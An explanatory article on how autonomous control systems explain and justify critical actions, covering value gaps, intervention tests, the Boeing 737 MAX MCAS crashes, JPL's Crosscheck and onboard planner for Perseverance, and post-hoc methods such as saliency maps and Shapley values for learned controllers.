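# How autonomous systems justify critical control actions, and how people use the reasons to change them

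## What is a critical control action, and what would justify one?

An autonomous system is a machine that acts on the physical world without waiting for a person to approve each step. Examples include cars that brake for themselves, flight software that moves an aircraft's tail surfaces, rovers that pick their own route across Mars, and chemical plants that open and close their own valves. Most of these machines still have a person whose job is to notice when the machine is wrong, and that person needs some idea of why it acted as it did. Baier, Keane and colleagues recall in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that people who worked on expert systems, the rule-based programs of an earlier generation of AI, long considered the ability to explain and justify decisions essential to deploying such a system.

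Much of the modern research field's early work dealt with classifiers, programs that take one input, give one answer and stop. A machine that steers or flies instead makes a long series of linked decisions, and each action changes the situation in which it makes the next decision.

### The control loop

Every such machine runs a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, a controller turns the measurements into an action, motors or valves carry the action out, and the sensors then measure a world that the action has changed. The controller is the part that decides, whether it consists of a few lines of code or a neural network with billions of parameters. (Air traffic controllers, confusingly, are people.)

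Engineers write some controllers by hand. Others come out of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formal setting, a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a transition function p that gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, so a learned policy is simply a controller that came from training. Training aims at the policy with the highest return, which is the total reward collected over time. Two further quantities describe how things are going:

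- V(s), the value function, is the expected return from state s onward.
- Q(s, a), the Q function, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

The designer fixes the reward. The values are usually estimates, and they can be badly wrong in situations that training rarely produced.

The operator is the person who supervises the system in use. On most turns of the loop, the operator does nothing, but occasionally they override a single action or ask for a lasting change to the controller. A safety driver in a test car may have a second to act, an air traffic controller a few minutes, and a rover planner most of a day.

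### Two meanings of "critical"

In ordinary engineering use, an action is critical if a wrong choice would do serious harm or if nobody could undo it in time. How critical it is depends on severity, reversibility and the time left to intervene, and an action can be critical by one of these measures but not another. For example, when a rover moves slowly into soft sand, there is plenty of time to think, but the rover may be unable to get back out.

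There is often less time to intervene than it seems. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Hard braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in about 12 metres, so it must start braking within the next 18 metres, which it covers in 1.3 seconds. A safety driver who needs one second to move a foot to the pedal has 0.3 seconds to judge whether the car will brake in time on its own.

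Reinforcement learning offers a second meaning. A state is critical when the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected return, and the value gap measures the difference:

gap(s) = (highest Q(s, a) over all actions) − (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions)

Suppose a car's designer sets the penalty for a collision at 1,000, for hard braking at 10 and for gentle braking at 2. When a pedestrian steps out, the chance of a collision is 90% if the car holds its speed, 30% if it brakes gently and 1% if it brakes hard. The Q value is −900 for holding speed, −300 − 2 = −302 for gentle braking and −10 − 10 = −20 for hard braking. On an empty stretch, the only danger is a 0.5% chance of being hit from behind if the car brakes hard. The last column shows a third case, in which a collision will happen whatever the car does.

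| Action | Pedestrian steps out | Clear road ahead | Collision certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | −900 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Brake gently | −302 | −2 | −1,002 |
| Brake hard | −20 | −15 | −1,010 |
| **Value gap** | **880** | **15** | **10** |

The results in the first two columns are what anyone would hope for, but those in the third are not. There, the measure ranks the moment before an unavoidable collision as less important than a clear road, and the best action is to hold speed, even though any real pedestrian would want the car to brake. The reward is at fault because it counts collisions but leaves out the car's speed at impact.

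The measure also depends on the penalties in other ways. Reducing the penalty for a collision from 1,000 to 20 lowers the gap for the pedestrian to 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the clear road, although the pedestrian is in just as much danger as before. The gap also depends on which actions are included. If swerving into a barrier is one of them, every state on a road with barriers has an enormous gap, because the car could always do something terrible. Comparing the best action with the second best avoids this problem and gives a gap of 282 for the pedestrian and 2 for the clear road.

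The value gap is still useful because a computer can calculate it for every state in a long recording and pick out the few moments that a person should look at. Deciding which actions could kill someone takes a separate hazard analysis by people who know the machine and its surroundings. A "critical control action" is best understood by its consequences, with the value gap as one imperfect way of finding candidates.

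### Causes and good reasons

Suppose a car brakes hard as it approaches a railway bridge. A cyclist stands at the kerb, and the bridge casts a shadow across the road. An explanation of the braking gives its cause, while a justification gives reasons why braking was right, which may not be what caused it. If the cyclist was about to pull out, the braking was justified, even if the car braked because the edge of the shadow triggered its obstacle detector. In that case the shadow explains the braking, and the car did the right thing by luck, since it would not have braked for the same cyclist on a cloudy day.

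A list of sensor readings may be a poor explanation of a machine's action when that action is part of a sequence, even if every reading is correct. Baier and colleagues point out that methods which highlight influential inputs leave out how an action serves the long-term objective and how the system expects to handle what follows. Planning researchers have addressed this gap with causal links, which connect an action to a later one that depends on it. For example, a rover switches on a heater at dawn because the drive an hour later needs warm motors, which a temperature reading alone would not show. But the later drive is a cause of the heating only if it was part of the computation that led to the heating, as it is in a planner that searches through future steps. In a trained network, the benefit of warm motors may have influenced training without being part of that morning's calculation.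 In that case, "because of the drive" is closer to a justification than to a causal explanation.

Suppose the car shows its passenger a message explaining why it braked. The explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the action, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. If a shadow caused the braking, "braking for shadow" is faithful, but most passengers would think it silly. "Braking for cyclist" is plausible but unfaithful, and "braking for green light" is neither faithful nor plausible. If the cyclist wobbles into the lane on an overcast day and the detector responds to the cyclist, "braking for cyclist" is both faithful and plausible.

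The passenger read the same words on both days. Asking people whether an explanation seems good measures only its plausibility. The plausible false message is also the most dangerous of the four, because a safety driver who believes it will learn to rely on the car's cyclist detection, which played no part in the car's action on the sunny day. The silly true message would at least lead an engineer to check the shadows.

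An engineer can tell the two days apart with an intervention test, which means changing the supposed cause, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the action changes. In a simulator, the engineer can run the bridge scene four times.

| Cyclist | Shadow | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Yes |
| Removed | Present | Yes |
| Present | Removed | No |
| Removed | Removed | No |

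The car braked because of the shadow, and the cyclist made no difference. Running all four combinations is worthwhile because other results would have pointed to different causes. If the car had braked whenever at least one of the two was present, either would have been enough by itself, and an engineer who removed only one would have wrongly concluded that it played no part. If the car had braked only when both were present, the cause would have been the two together.

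Holding everything else fixed is the hard part. A cyclist appears in the camera image, in the radar return and perhaps in the controller's memory of the past second, so deleting the cyclist from the image alone gives the controller contradictory evidence. A badly edited patch where the cyclist was may itself change the behaviour. If the controller is partly random, a single run with the cyclist and a single run without is weak evidence, and the engineer has to compare how often the car brakes over many runs of each.

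### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The controller involved followed a short rule and used no machine learning, which makes the case a clean example of what happens when an operator cannot see the cause of an action.

The new engines on the MAX tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how it worked. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) exceeded a threshold. It then moved the horizontal stabilizer, the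 small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the angle still read high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The reading came from one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on each push from 0.6° to 2.5° of stabilizer movement. The stabilizer had only 4.2° of nose-down travel, so two uncorrected pushes could take it to the stop. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not interrupt MCAS.

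Pilots knew none of this, because MCAS appeared in neither their flight manual nor their training. Boeing had proposed leaving it out in 2016, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had accepted the proposal. The argument was that MCAS worked in the background, crews would not encounter it in normal flight, and an existing emergency procedure would cover a failure. The aircraft was also supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, that alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about a fifth of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not.

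On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one. That single error set off the stick shaker, which rattles the captain's control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the two airspeed readings and the two altitude readings disagreed. The first officer looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. After the crew extended the flaps and retracted them again, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain repeatedly countered it with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

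The pilots could have cut power to the stabilizer motor with two cutout switches, as the procedure for a "runaway stabilizer" requires. But a runaway is typically a continuous movement, and this one stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switch, then started again five seconds later. The noise of the stick shaker may also have covered the sound of the turning trim wheel.

A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a third pilot, riding in the spare seat, recognised what was happening and talked the other two through the remedy. According to the NTSB, the captain set the switches to cutout, set them back to normal, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the power again. This was an intervention test. It came after 12 activations and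 took the crew 3 minutes and 40 seconds. It showed that the trouble came through the electric trim, which was all the crew needed to know to land safely, but it could not show that a sensor was at fault. The captain logged the alerts but not his use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

The second crash is evidence that telling pilots which switch to use does not guarantee recovery, especially when the column is shaking and the ground is close. After the first crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them there. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches, and the flight recorder data are consistent with their having used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling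 hard on the column. The data suggest that trim power was back on about half a minute before impact. Two brief nose-up corrections followed, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. Knowing about MCAS would probably still have improved the first crew's chances.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and rated the hazard "major", the second of four levels (minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic). The rating depended on pilots promptly recognising and correcting the stabilizer's movement. In the simulator sessions used to support the rating, Boeing moved the stabilizer without simulating a false sensor reading, so the test pilots faced none of the other alerts that such a reading would cause. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. The official judgement of how critical the action was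 therefore depended on an assumption about what pilots would be able to see. A more severe rating would have required a deeper failure analysis and probably a second sensor.

As in the braking car example, the explanation for each push can be separated from its justification. Every push had a faithful one-line explanation, that the left sensor read above the threshold. The justification, that the aircraft was close to a stall, was false every time. If pilots had been able to see that explanation beside the right sensor's reading, they could have checked one sensor against the other.

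### What a reason is for

Whether that line would have been a good enough reason depends on what someone wants to use it for. Baier and colleagues observe that developers of single-decision systems tend to assume an explanation has one fixed purpose, whereas explanations from a system that acts over time may have to serve several.

A pilot deciding whether to accept or override a push needs only a little information, but needs it immediately. The stated cause should be something the pilot can check, such as a sensor reading shown beside a second sensor's reading. It also helps to know the action's purpose, because a pilot who knows the push is meant to prevent a stall can judge whether the aircraft is near one.

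"The left sensor reads high" explains why MCAS has just pushed the nose down. To predict the next push, the pilot also needs to know that MCAS will act again five seconds after the trim switch is released, for as long as the flaps are up. On flight 610, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes during the emergency, which disabled MCAS, and then retracted them. Nothing in front of them indicated that the flaps affected MCAS.

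Correcting the system requires knowing which part to change, which depends on how far the correction should reach, from a single action to the whole controller. Replacing the sensor would have repaired one aircraft, while making the software compare both sensors would have dealt with the same fault across the fleet. The mechanics who worked on the Lion Air aircraft between its last two flights did not find the fault. They had a log full of symptoms but no sensor-disagreement alert to connect them.

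Investigators come last and have the most time. They look for every cause, including design decisions made years earlier, and have to decide which to put first. Investigators of the Ethiopian crash chose differently. The Ethiopian final report, as quoted by the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, gives repeated MCAS inputs from a false sensor reading as the most probable cause. The summary line of *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from the French air accident bureau (BEA), lists a damaged sensor, inappropriate crew actions and the activation of MCAS. An intervention test might not settle which cause comes first, since removing any one of the three could have saved the aircraft. Choosing among them is partly a judgement about who ought to have acted differently, so investigators need the justifications people had at the time as well as the causes.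 They also need a recording, because without the flight recorders nobody could have said how many times MCAS pushed the nose down, or what the crew did in the five seconds between.

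## How does a system that plans from stated rules explain its choices?

MCAS followed a one-line rule, so a single sensor reading could explain each time it pushed the plane's nose down. Planning systems also follow written rules, but a plan for a Mars rover can combine 30 activities with several constraints each, and nobody can trace by eye how these led to the final plan.

A planner is a program that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. A scheduler chooses when each action happens, and an optimiser looks for the best option that obeys every constraint. All three work from a model, which here means a written description of the goals, the possible actions and the limits. A learned controller has no such description. Planners, schedulers and optimisers are the easiest autonomous systems to explain because a program can compute the reason for an action from the same model used to choose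 it.

The intervention test is also easier with a scheduler, because an engineer can delete one constraint, leave the rest of the input unchanged and run the program again. In the railway bridge example, the hard part was removing the cyclist cleanly from every sensor's data.

Suppose a rover has to photograph a rock with a camera on its arm. The activity takes 60 minutes and must fit between 10:00 and 12:00, and the arm is free only from 11:30 to 14:00. Each period is long enough on its own, but they overlap for only 30 minutes, so the activity can't be scheduled.

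The two constraints form a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that cannot all be met together but can be if any one is dropped. The planners could resolve it by extending the window to 12:30, by freeing the arm at 11:00, or by partly relaxing both, with the window open until 12:15 and the arm free from 11:15. "The arm was busy" would be a true but incomplete reason, and someone who read only that might rearrange the arm's whole morning when a later deadline would have caused no problems.

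### Scheduling a day on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates the Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021. On most earlier rovers, people arranged the day's activities by hand. For Perseverance, JPL wrote a scheduler called Copilot that runs on Earth, and another for the rover's own computer that uses the same core algorithm. It also built Crosscheck, a tool that shows how Copilot assembled a schedule and why some activities did not make it in. (None of these is a language model, unlike the system that NASA used to plan the route of a drive in December 2025.)

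Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, describe the scheduler and Crosscheck in detail. Each activity comes with a priority, an expected duration and a set of allowed start times. It may need a particular part of the rover, such as the arm, or need another activity to finish first. It may also need the rover to be in a certain state, for example with the drill stowed. The scheduler then does the following:

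1. It takes the activity with the highest priority that it has not yet tried.
2. For each constraint, it works out the valid intervals, which are the stretches of time in which that constraint would hold for the activity's whole duration. It then keeps only the times that all the constraints share.
3. Within those times, it looks for a start that leaves room for any heating the activity needs and for the rover to be awake, without draining the battery too far or drawing too much power at once.
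4. It places the activity, or marks it as failed, and moves on. It never moves or removes an activity that it has already placed.

The rover's computer is too slow for backtracking, which means going back to revise earlier choices. Its processor is more than a thousand times slower than a desktop chip from 2016, and the scheduler can use only part of its capacity. Copilot runs on Earth and has enough computing power to backtrack, but JPL left the feature out so that planners would get used to the behaviour they would later see on Mars.

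As a result, the scheduler can fail to place an activity even though a schedule that includes it exists. Suppose the arm in the example is busy until 11:30 because the scheduler has already placed a 90-minute drilling activity at 10:00. Drilling was allowed at any time before 14:00, so starting it at 11:00 would have left the arm free for the photograph from 10:00 to 11:00. The scheduler never tries this. The explanation "no room for the photograph" is accurate for this run, but it does not mean that the day is too full.

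### Finding what got in the way

To repair a failure like this, a planner needs to know which earlier activity caused it. Crosscheck looks for the first failure step, the earliest point in the priority order at which the failed activity could no longer have been scheduled.

Suppose the scheduler placed 16 activities before it tried the photograph, and drilling was the fifth. To find which activity first blocked the photograph, Crosscheck uses a binary search, which halves the range each time and is faster than rerunning the scheduler 16 times. It first runs the scheduler with only the first eight activities and then the photograph, which doesn't fit. With the first four, the photograph fits. With six it doesn't, and with five it still doesn't. After four runs, Crosscheck has found that the photograph stops fitting when the scheduler adds the fifth activity, drilling. Changing the constraints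 on activities 6 to 16 cannot help yet, although one of them may also block the photograph once drilling has moved.

A binary search works only if an activity that has become impossible stays impossible as more activities are added to the plan. A requirement that a later activity can satisfy would break this assumption. For example, if the photograph requires the drill to be stowed and the seventh activity stows it, the photograph would be impossible after five activities but possible after seven. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial plan includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

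Once Crosscheck has the step, it looks for the constraints that conflict. It checks whether any single constraint leaves no valid time, then whether any pair does, then any group of three, and stops at the first size where it finds a conflict. In the photograph example, it would stop at pairs, because the time window and the arm together leave no valid time.

If each constraint allowed only one unbroken stretch of time, no minimal conflict would ever involve more than two of them. The constraint that starts latest and the one that ends earliest would already be enough to rule the activity out. Larger conflicts need constraints with gaps, as in this case of another 60-minute activity:

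| Constraint | Times that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Time window | 10:00–12:00 |
| Arm is free | 10:00–11:00 and 13:00–14:00 |
| No radio pass | 11:00–12:00 and 13:00–14:00 |

Any two of these share a full hour, but all three share nothing. A planner who checked them in pairs would find no problem.

In the worst case, the search examines every subset of the constraints, and n constraints have 2ⁿ subsets. Agrawal and colleagues put the total work at O(n2ⁿ), which means it grows in proportion to n × 2ⁿ. Twenty constraints have about a million subsets, and forty have about a trillion. Crosscheck avoids this problem by first combining all constraints of the same type, which leaves only seven types to compare. On realistic plans, the largest conflict had three members. The developers knew of a faster algorithm, Junker's QuickXplain (2001), but the search was not what slowed Crosscheck down.

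A faster search would not solve everything, because one failure can have many minimal conflicts. In principle, 20 constraints can have as many as 184,756, far too many for anyone to read. Even two conflicts can be awkward to resolve, as in one Crosscheck example where an activity had to run alongside another that needed the same equipment, and their allowed start times did not match. The dependency on the other activity was part of both conflicts, so removing it would have resolved both, whereas widening the start times would have resolved only one.

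Crosscheck stops at the smallest size of conflict it finds, so a conflict among three constraints may appear only after the planner has fixed a conflict between two.

### From a reason to a repair

*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways planners can make room for an activity that could not be scheduled. They can change that activity's constraints, change the constraints of the activity that blocked it, or change something placed even earlier so that the blocking activity moves. If no activity puts the rover into the required state, planners may have to add one.

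The choice of which constraint to change depends on things that are not in the model. When an activity clashes with a radio pass, the logic allows either one to move, but the science planners cannot move the pass, so in practice they change the activity's start times. Crosscheck identifies which constraints need to change, and the planners work out by how much. In 2020, its developers listed explicit suggestions as future work.

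Energy failures are harder to attribute to one activity. The last activity placed may have caused a shortage only because several others had already used most of the battery. Crosscheck therefore lists everything that used energy up to a chosen moment, with the largest users first. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, heating the drive motors had used about 836,000 joules and heating the arm about 583,000, together more than 90% of the total. Planners would not find this heating among the activities they had requested, because the scheduler adds it automatically. The list could also mislead, because it included activities from before the battery was last full, which had no effect on a later shortage.

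The planners tested Crosscheck in weekly sessions during its development. Agrawal and colleagues report that the planners could usually tell what to change just from the notes attached to a failed activity. Terms such as "valid interval" were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background, and users needed to know that the scheduler works in priority order to understand the full display. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from the tool's developers and includes no error counts or comparison with planners who did not have Crosscheck.

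### When the rover began to reschedule itself

Crosscheck was in use within weeks of landing. At first, people still chose the times of activities, and Copilot added the heating and the periods when the rover had to be awake. Gaines, Chien and colleagues report in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (2022) that the operations team used Crosscheck to understand both the scheduler and the constraints on activities that people had placed by hand.

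The rover itself followed a fixed timetable. Planners allowed plenty of extra time because an activity that overran could cancel the next one. Parjan and Gaines report in *In OBP We Trust* that activities on the earlier Curiosity rover finished 28% sooner than planned on average. The rover then waited, awake and using energy, until the next start time.

The On Board Planner took over primary operations on 5 October 2023. People now send the rover a list of activities with their constraints, and the planner chooses the times. It builds a new schedule when something changes significantly, such as when an activity fails or ends much earlier than expected. Between schedules, a second program can move the next activity earlier or later. The rover revises its schedule 16 times a day on average, according to the conference talk abstract *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026).

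This limits what Crosscheck can explain. It still shows why an activity fails in the schedule made on Earth, so planners can fix the problem before sending the plan, but the rover may do something quite different. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) notes that the team can no longer tell from the plan alone what happened and when, as it once could. JPL added a dashboard that shows how the onboard schedule changed during the day, and a program that rewrites the original plan with the actual times.

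Even if the team runs the same algorithm on Earth, its schedule can differ from the rover's, because the ground simulation has to predict temperatures and battery charge that the rover can measure. Suppose a drive ends 40 minutes early on a warm afternoon and the rover moves its next observation earlier. The ground schedule contains no reason for the new time, so the team has to work out the reason from the data the rover sends back.

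JPL made this easier by initially restricting what the planner could do. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a first phase in which the planner could start activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order. This made the rover's behaviour easier to predict but prevented some of the savings. Once operators trusted the system, lifting the restrictions became the main priority. In the second phase, the planner could reorder activities and add optional ones if there was enough time and energy.

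*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had run 384 plans over 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. None of its faults had forced a return to fixed timetables. In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) reported that science productivity had risen by more than 10%, and *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a significant drop in idle time. These results for the planner do not show how much its explanations contributed, though operators might not have accepted it without them.

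### "Why this and not that?"

Crosscheck mostly answers questions about activities missing from the plan. People also ask about activities that are in it, such as why drilling is at 10:00 and not at 11:00. An answer to such a question is a contrastive explanation. Baier and colleagues count contrastive explanation among the more popular recent approaches in planning and cite 2019 work by Cashmore and colleagues.

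The system adds the person's alternative to its model as a constraint, plans again and compares the two plans. If no valid plan includes the alternative, the system explains why by giving a minimal conflict, a smallest set of constraints that cannot all be met together. If the new plan is valid but worse, the system explains its choice by giving the difference, for example "drilling at 11:00 would use 15% more energy". If the new plan is just as good or better, the person has found an improvement.

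In the rover example, forcing drilling to start at 11:00 makes room for the photograph. The scheduler did not choose 11:00 because it placed drilling first, at the earliest allowed time, and never evaluated 11:00. Asking why the planner did not choose a different time would probably reveal many such cases on Perseverance. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, warn that operators may expect the planner to minimise heating or time awake and be surprised when it does not. They recommend teaching people that nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its constraints allow, even if a later start would save energy.

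Unlike an intervention test, the contrastive method changes the action itself and checks what would follow, so its answer is often closer to a justification than to an explanation. If drilling at 11:00 had wasted energy, that would have been a good reason to drill at 10:00, but not the reason the scheduler chose 10:00, because it never compared the two times. If a planner does compare complete plans and choose the one that uses the fewest resources, the extra resources an alternative would need can be both the justification for the choice and its cause.

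The comparison also depends on how well the program plans the second time. A scheduler that does not backtrack may produce a poor plan around a good suggestion, and the person will wrongly conclude that the suggestion was bad. The wording of the question matters too, because "Why not at 11:00?" might mean exactly 11:00 or any time later in the morning, and the two constraints can lead to different plans.

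### Correcting the person's picture

Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the person is mistaken about the task. Listing the planner's steps then does little to help. Model reconciliation looks for the smallest correction to the person's understanding of the task that would make the plan look right. Baier and colleagues cite work on this method by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) and by Vasileiou and colleagues (2022).

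The method needs the planner's own model and an estimate of what the person believes. The plan is the best one under the planner's model but not under the person's. The program lists the differences between the two models and searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the plan the best one under both.

Suppose a scientist wants the rover's arm to move as early as possible and asks why the plan starts it at 10:40. The scientist believes that the rover wakes at 10:00 and that the arm can move at once. In the planner's model, the rover wakes at 09:00, the arm needs 40 minutes of heating, and the heater may not run before 10:00. The scientist is also wrong about the time of the evening radio pass. The program only needs to explain that the arm needs 40 minutes of heating, since adding that to the scientist's 10:00 start gives 10:40. It can leave out the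 radio pass, which is irrelevant to the question.

The short answer is easy to understand, but learning more may overturn it. If the scientist later learns that the rover was awake at 09:00, the plan looks an hour late again, because the heating could apparently have finished at 09:40. The plan makes sense again only when the scientist also learns about the limit on the heater. A program can look for corrections that no further fact from the planner's model would overturn, but the explanation then gets longer, and here it would have to include the heater limit from the start.

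Estimating what the person believes is a bigger problem, because a program cannot look it up. JPL used training to deal with differences like these. Waldram describes a seven-session "flight school", with more than ten hours of material, that over 150 staff took before the onboard planner entered regular use. Classes correct the misunderstandings teachers expect, but they cannot prepare people for every odd rule in the software.

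One such rule appears in the tests that Parjan and Gaines describe. An activity can depend on another activity *not* having been scheduled. If that other activity does not exist in the current plan or the last two, the software treats the condition as false, even though the activity has not been scheduled. An operator who read "condition not met: activity X not scheduled" would reasonably think the message was a mistake. Model reconciliation is meant to supply the kind of fact this operator is missing, which is how the software treats activities that do not exist.

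### When the model is wrong

All of these methods assume the planner's model is accurate. Suppose the battery must stay above 40%, and the model on the ground predicts that an extra observation would take it down to 38%. Crosscheck would report that the planner left out the observation for lack of energy. If the battery on Mars would really have stayed at 50%, this report would correctly explain the planner's decision, even though the rover had enough energy for the observation.

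The ground model for the Perseverance rover uses cautious assumptions about power, so planners can mark activities as optional. These are left out of the model's energy budget, and the rover decides whether to run them. Hazelrig and colleagues note that optional activities tend to run even when the ground model would have predicted too little energy for them. According to Chien's 2025 talk, 96% of optional activities ran successfully over more than 300 Martian days. Some of those would have fit within the ground model's energy limits anyway, so the figure does not measure how often the model is wrong.

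Hazelrig and colleagues also report that the mission was using three power models that it had not reconciled. Workarounds for heating had reduced the planner's safety margins in ways users could not see, so the rover sometimes seemed to violate the laws of physics. By March 2025, the team had filed 25 incident reports related to the new system, out of 159 for the mission over the same period. Waldram lists inconsistent power models among the contributing causes, along with a ground model that wrongly recorded which activities could run at the same time.

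Model reconciliation can make such errors worse, because it always brings the person's model closer to the planner's. If a scientist correctly believes that the observation would fit, a clear and logically valid correction would replace that true belief with a false one. A contrastive explanation has the same weakness, since it would predict a flat battery for a plan that would have worked.

How to explain events that a system's model did not capture is an open question, according to Baier and colleagues. Searching the model cannot reveal a cause that is not in it, but the record of what the rover did can at least show that something is missing. If the battery ends the day fuller than predicted week after week, the power model needs correcting, and relaxing the constraints on individual activities will not fix the error.

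## How can a learned controller's actions be explained after the fact?

A learned controller has no written model that engineers can search for reasons. The network that brakes a car is a long list of numbers, and an engineer can't look up which of them stands for "pedestrian". Engineers therefore often rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the decision. Many of these methods need only the controller's inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any controller. But a post-hoc explanation isn't guaranteed to match what the controller did.

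The main methods answer different questions about the same action:

| Method | Question | Possible answer when a car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs mattered? | The pixels near the kerb |
| Counterfactual state | What change would have led to a different action? | The pedestrian being 15 metres further away |
| Surrogate tree | What simple rule gives roughly the same actions? | Brake if an object is within 25 metres and getting closer |
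| Reward decomposition | What did the car stand to gain and lose? | More safety, less progress and comfort |
| Policy summary | How does the controller act when it matters most? | Clips of its ten most critical moments |

### Which inputs mattered?

Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on the decision. For camera images, the scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small patch of the image with grey, run the controller again and record how much its output changes, then move the patch and repeat until every part of the image has been covered. Other methods compute the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.

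To explain a choice, the method has to measure how the chosen action compares with the others. Suppose a low battery reduces the Q value of every action by 50. This doesn't change the car's choice, but a map based on the highest Q value would highlight the battery reading. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) found that attributions computed from a value function have no relation to the agent's behaviour or performance.

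In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) used the gradient of the highest Q value to explain a network that steers a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. The gradients for the zone's coordinates peaked as the aircraft passed close to its edge, which the researchers described as "heightened awareness". But the zone was always in the middle of the grid, so the network could not learn from training what would happen if those coordinates changed. A better test would be to move the zone and see whether the aircraft avoids its new position.

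Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit among inputs more carefully. To calculate an input's Shapley value, a program reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much that input changes the probability of the action. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a car that turns right at a junction where a sign shows a direction and a distance. Without the sign, it would turn right half the time. Suppose either piece of information is enough to make it turn right every time. Whichever is revealed first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.25. If the car uses only the direction, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. Removing one input at a time would give neither input any credit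 in the first case, because the car would still turn right using the other.

The exact calculation covers 2ⁿ combinations for n inputs, so programs have to approximate it when there are many inputs, as *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Hiding an input is also a problem, because a network needs a number in every slot. One option is to fill in values that usually occur alongside the known inputs. If a car's controller uses radar and ignores the camera, this option still gives the camera some of the credit, because a cyclist in the camera image makes a radar return likely, even though covering the lens wouldn't change the car's actions. Another option is to fill in random values regardless of the known inputs. The camera then correctly gets no credit, but the controller has to respond to impossible scenes, such as a radar return from a cyclist on a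 road that the camera shows to be empty.

### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

Much of the evidence on saliency maps comes from Atari video games, where researchers can change the scene and run the controller again. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) lists 46 claims about agents' behaviour that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had any further experimental evidence.

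In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel that a trained controller had opened through the bricks, which led to a popular claim that the controller had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, expecting the highlight to move with the tunnel. The highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlight was therefore no longer good evidence that the controller aimed at tunnels, though it may still have aimed at some, since the experiment measured the map and not the controller's aim.

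In a maze game called Amidar, the score on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it now and then or replaced it with random numbers. These changes made the controller play worse to differing degrees, but the saliency hardly changed, so the maps could not show which changes would do the most damage. The researchers also found no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames between how close enemies were and how salient they were, although the maps had given the impression that closer enemies were more salient. Moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

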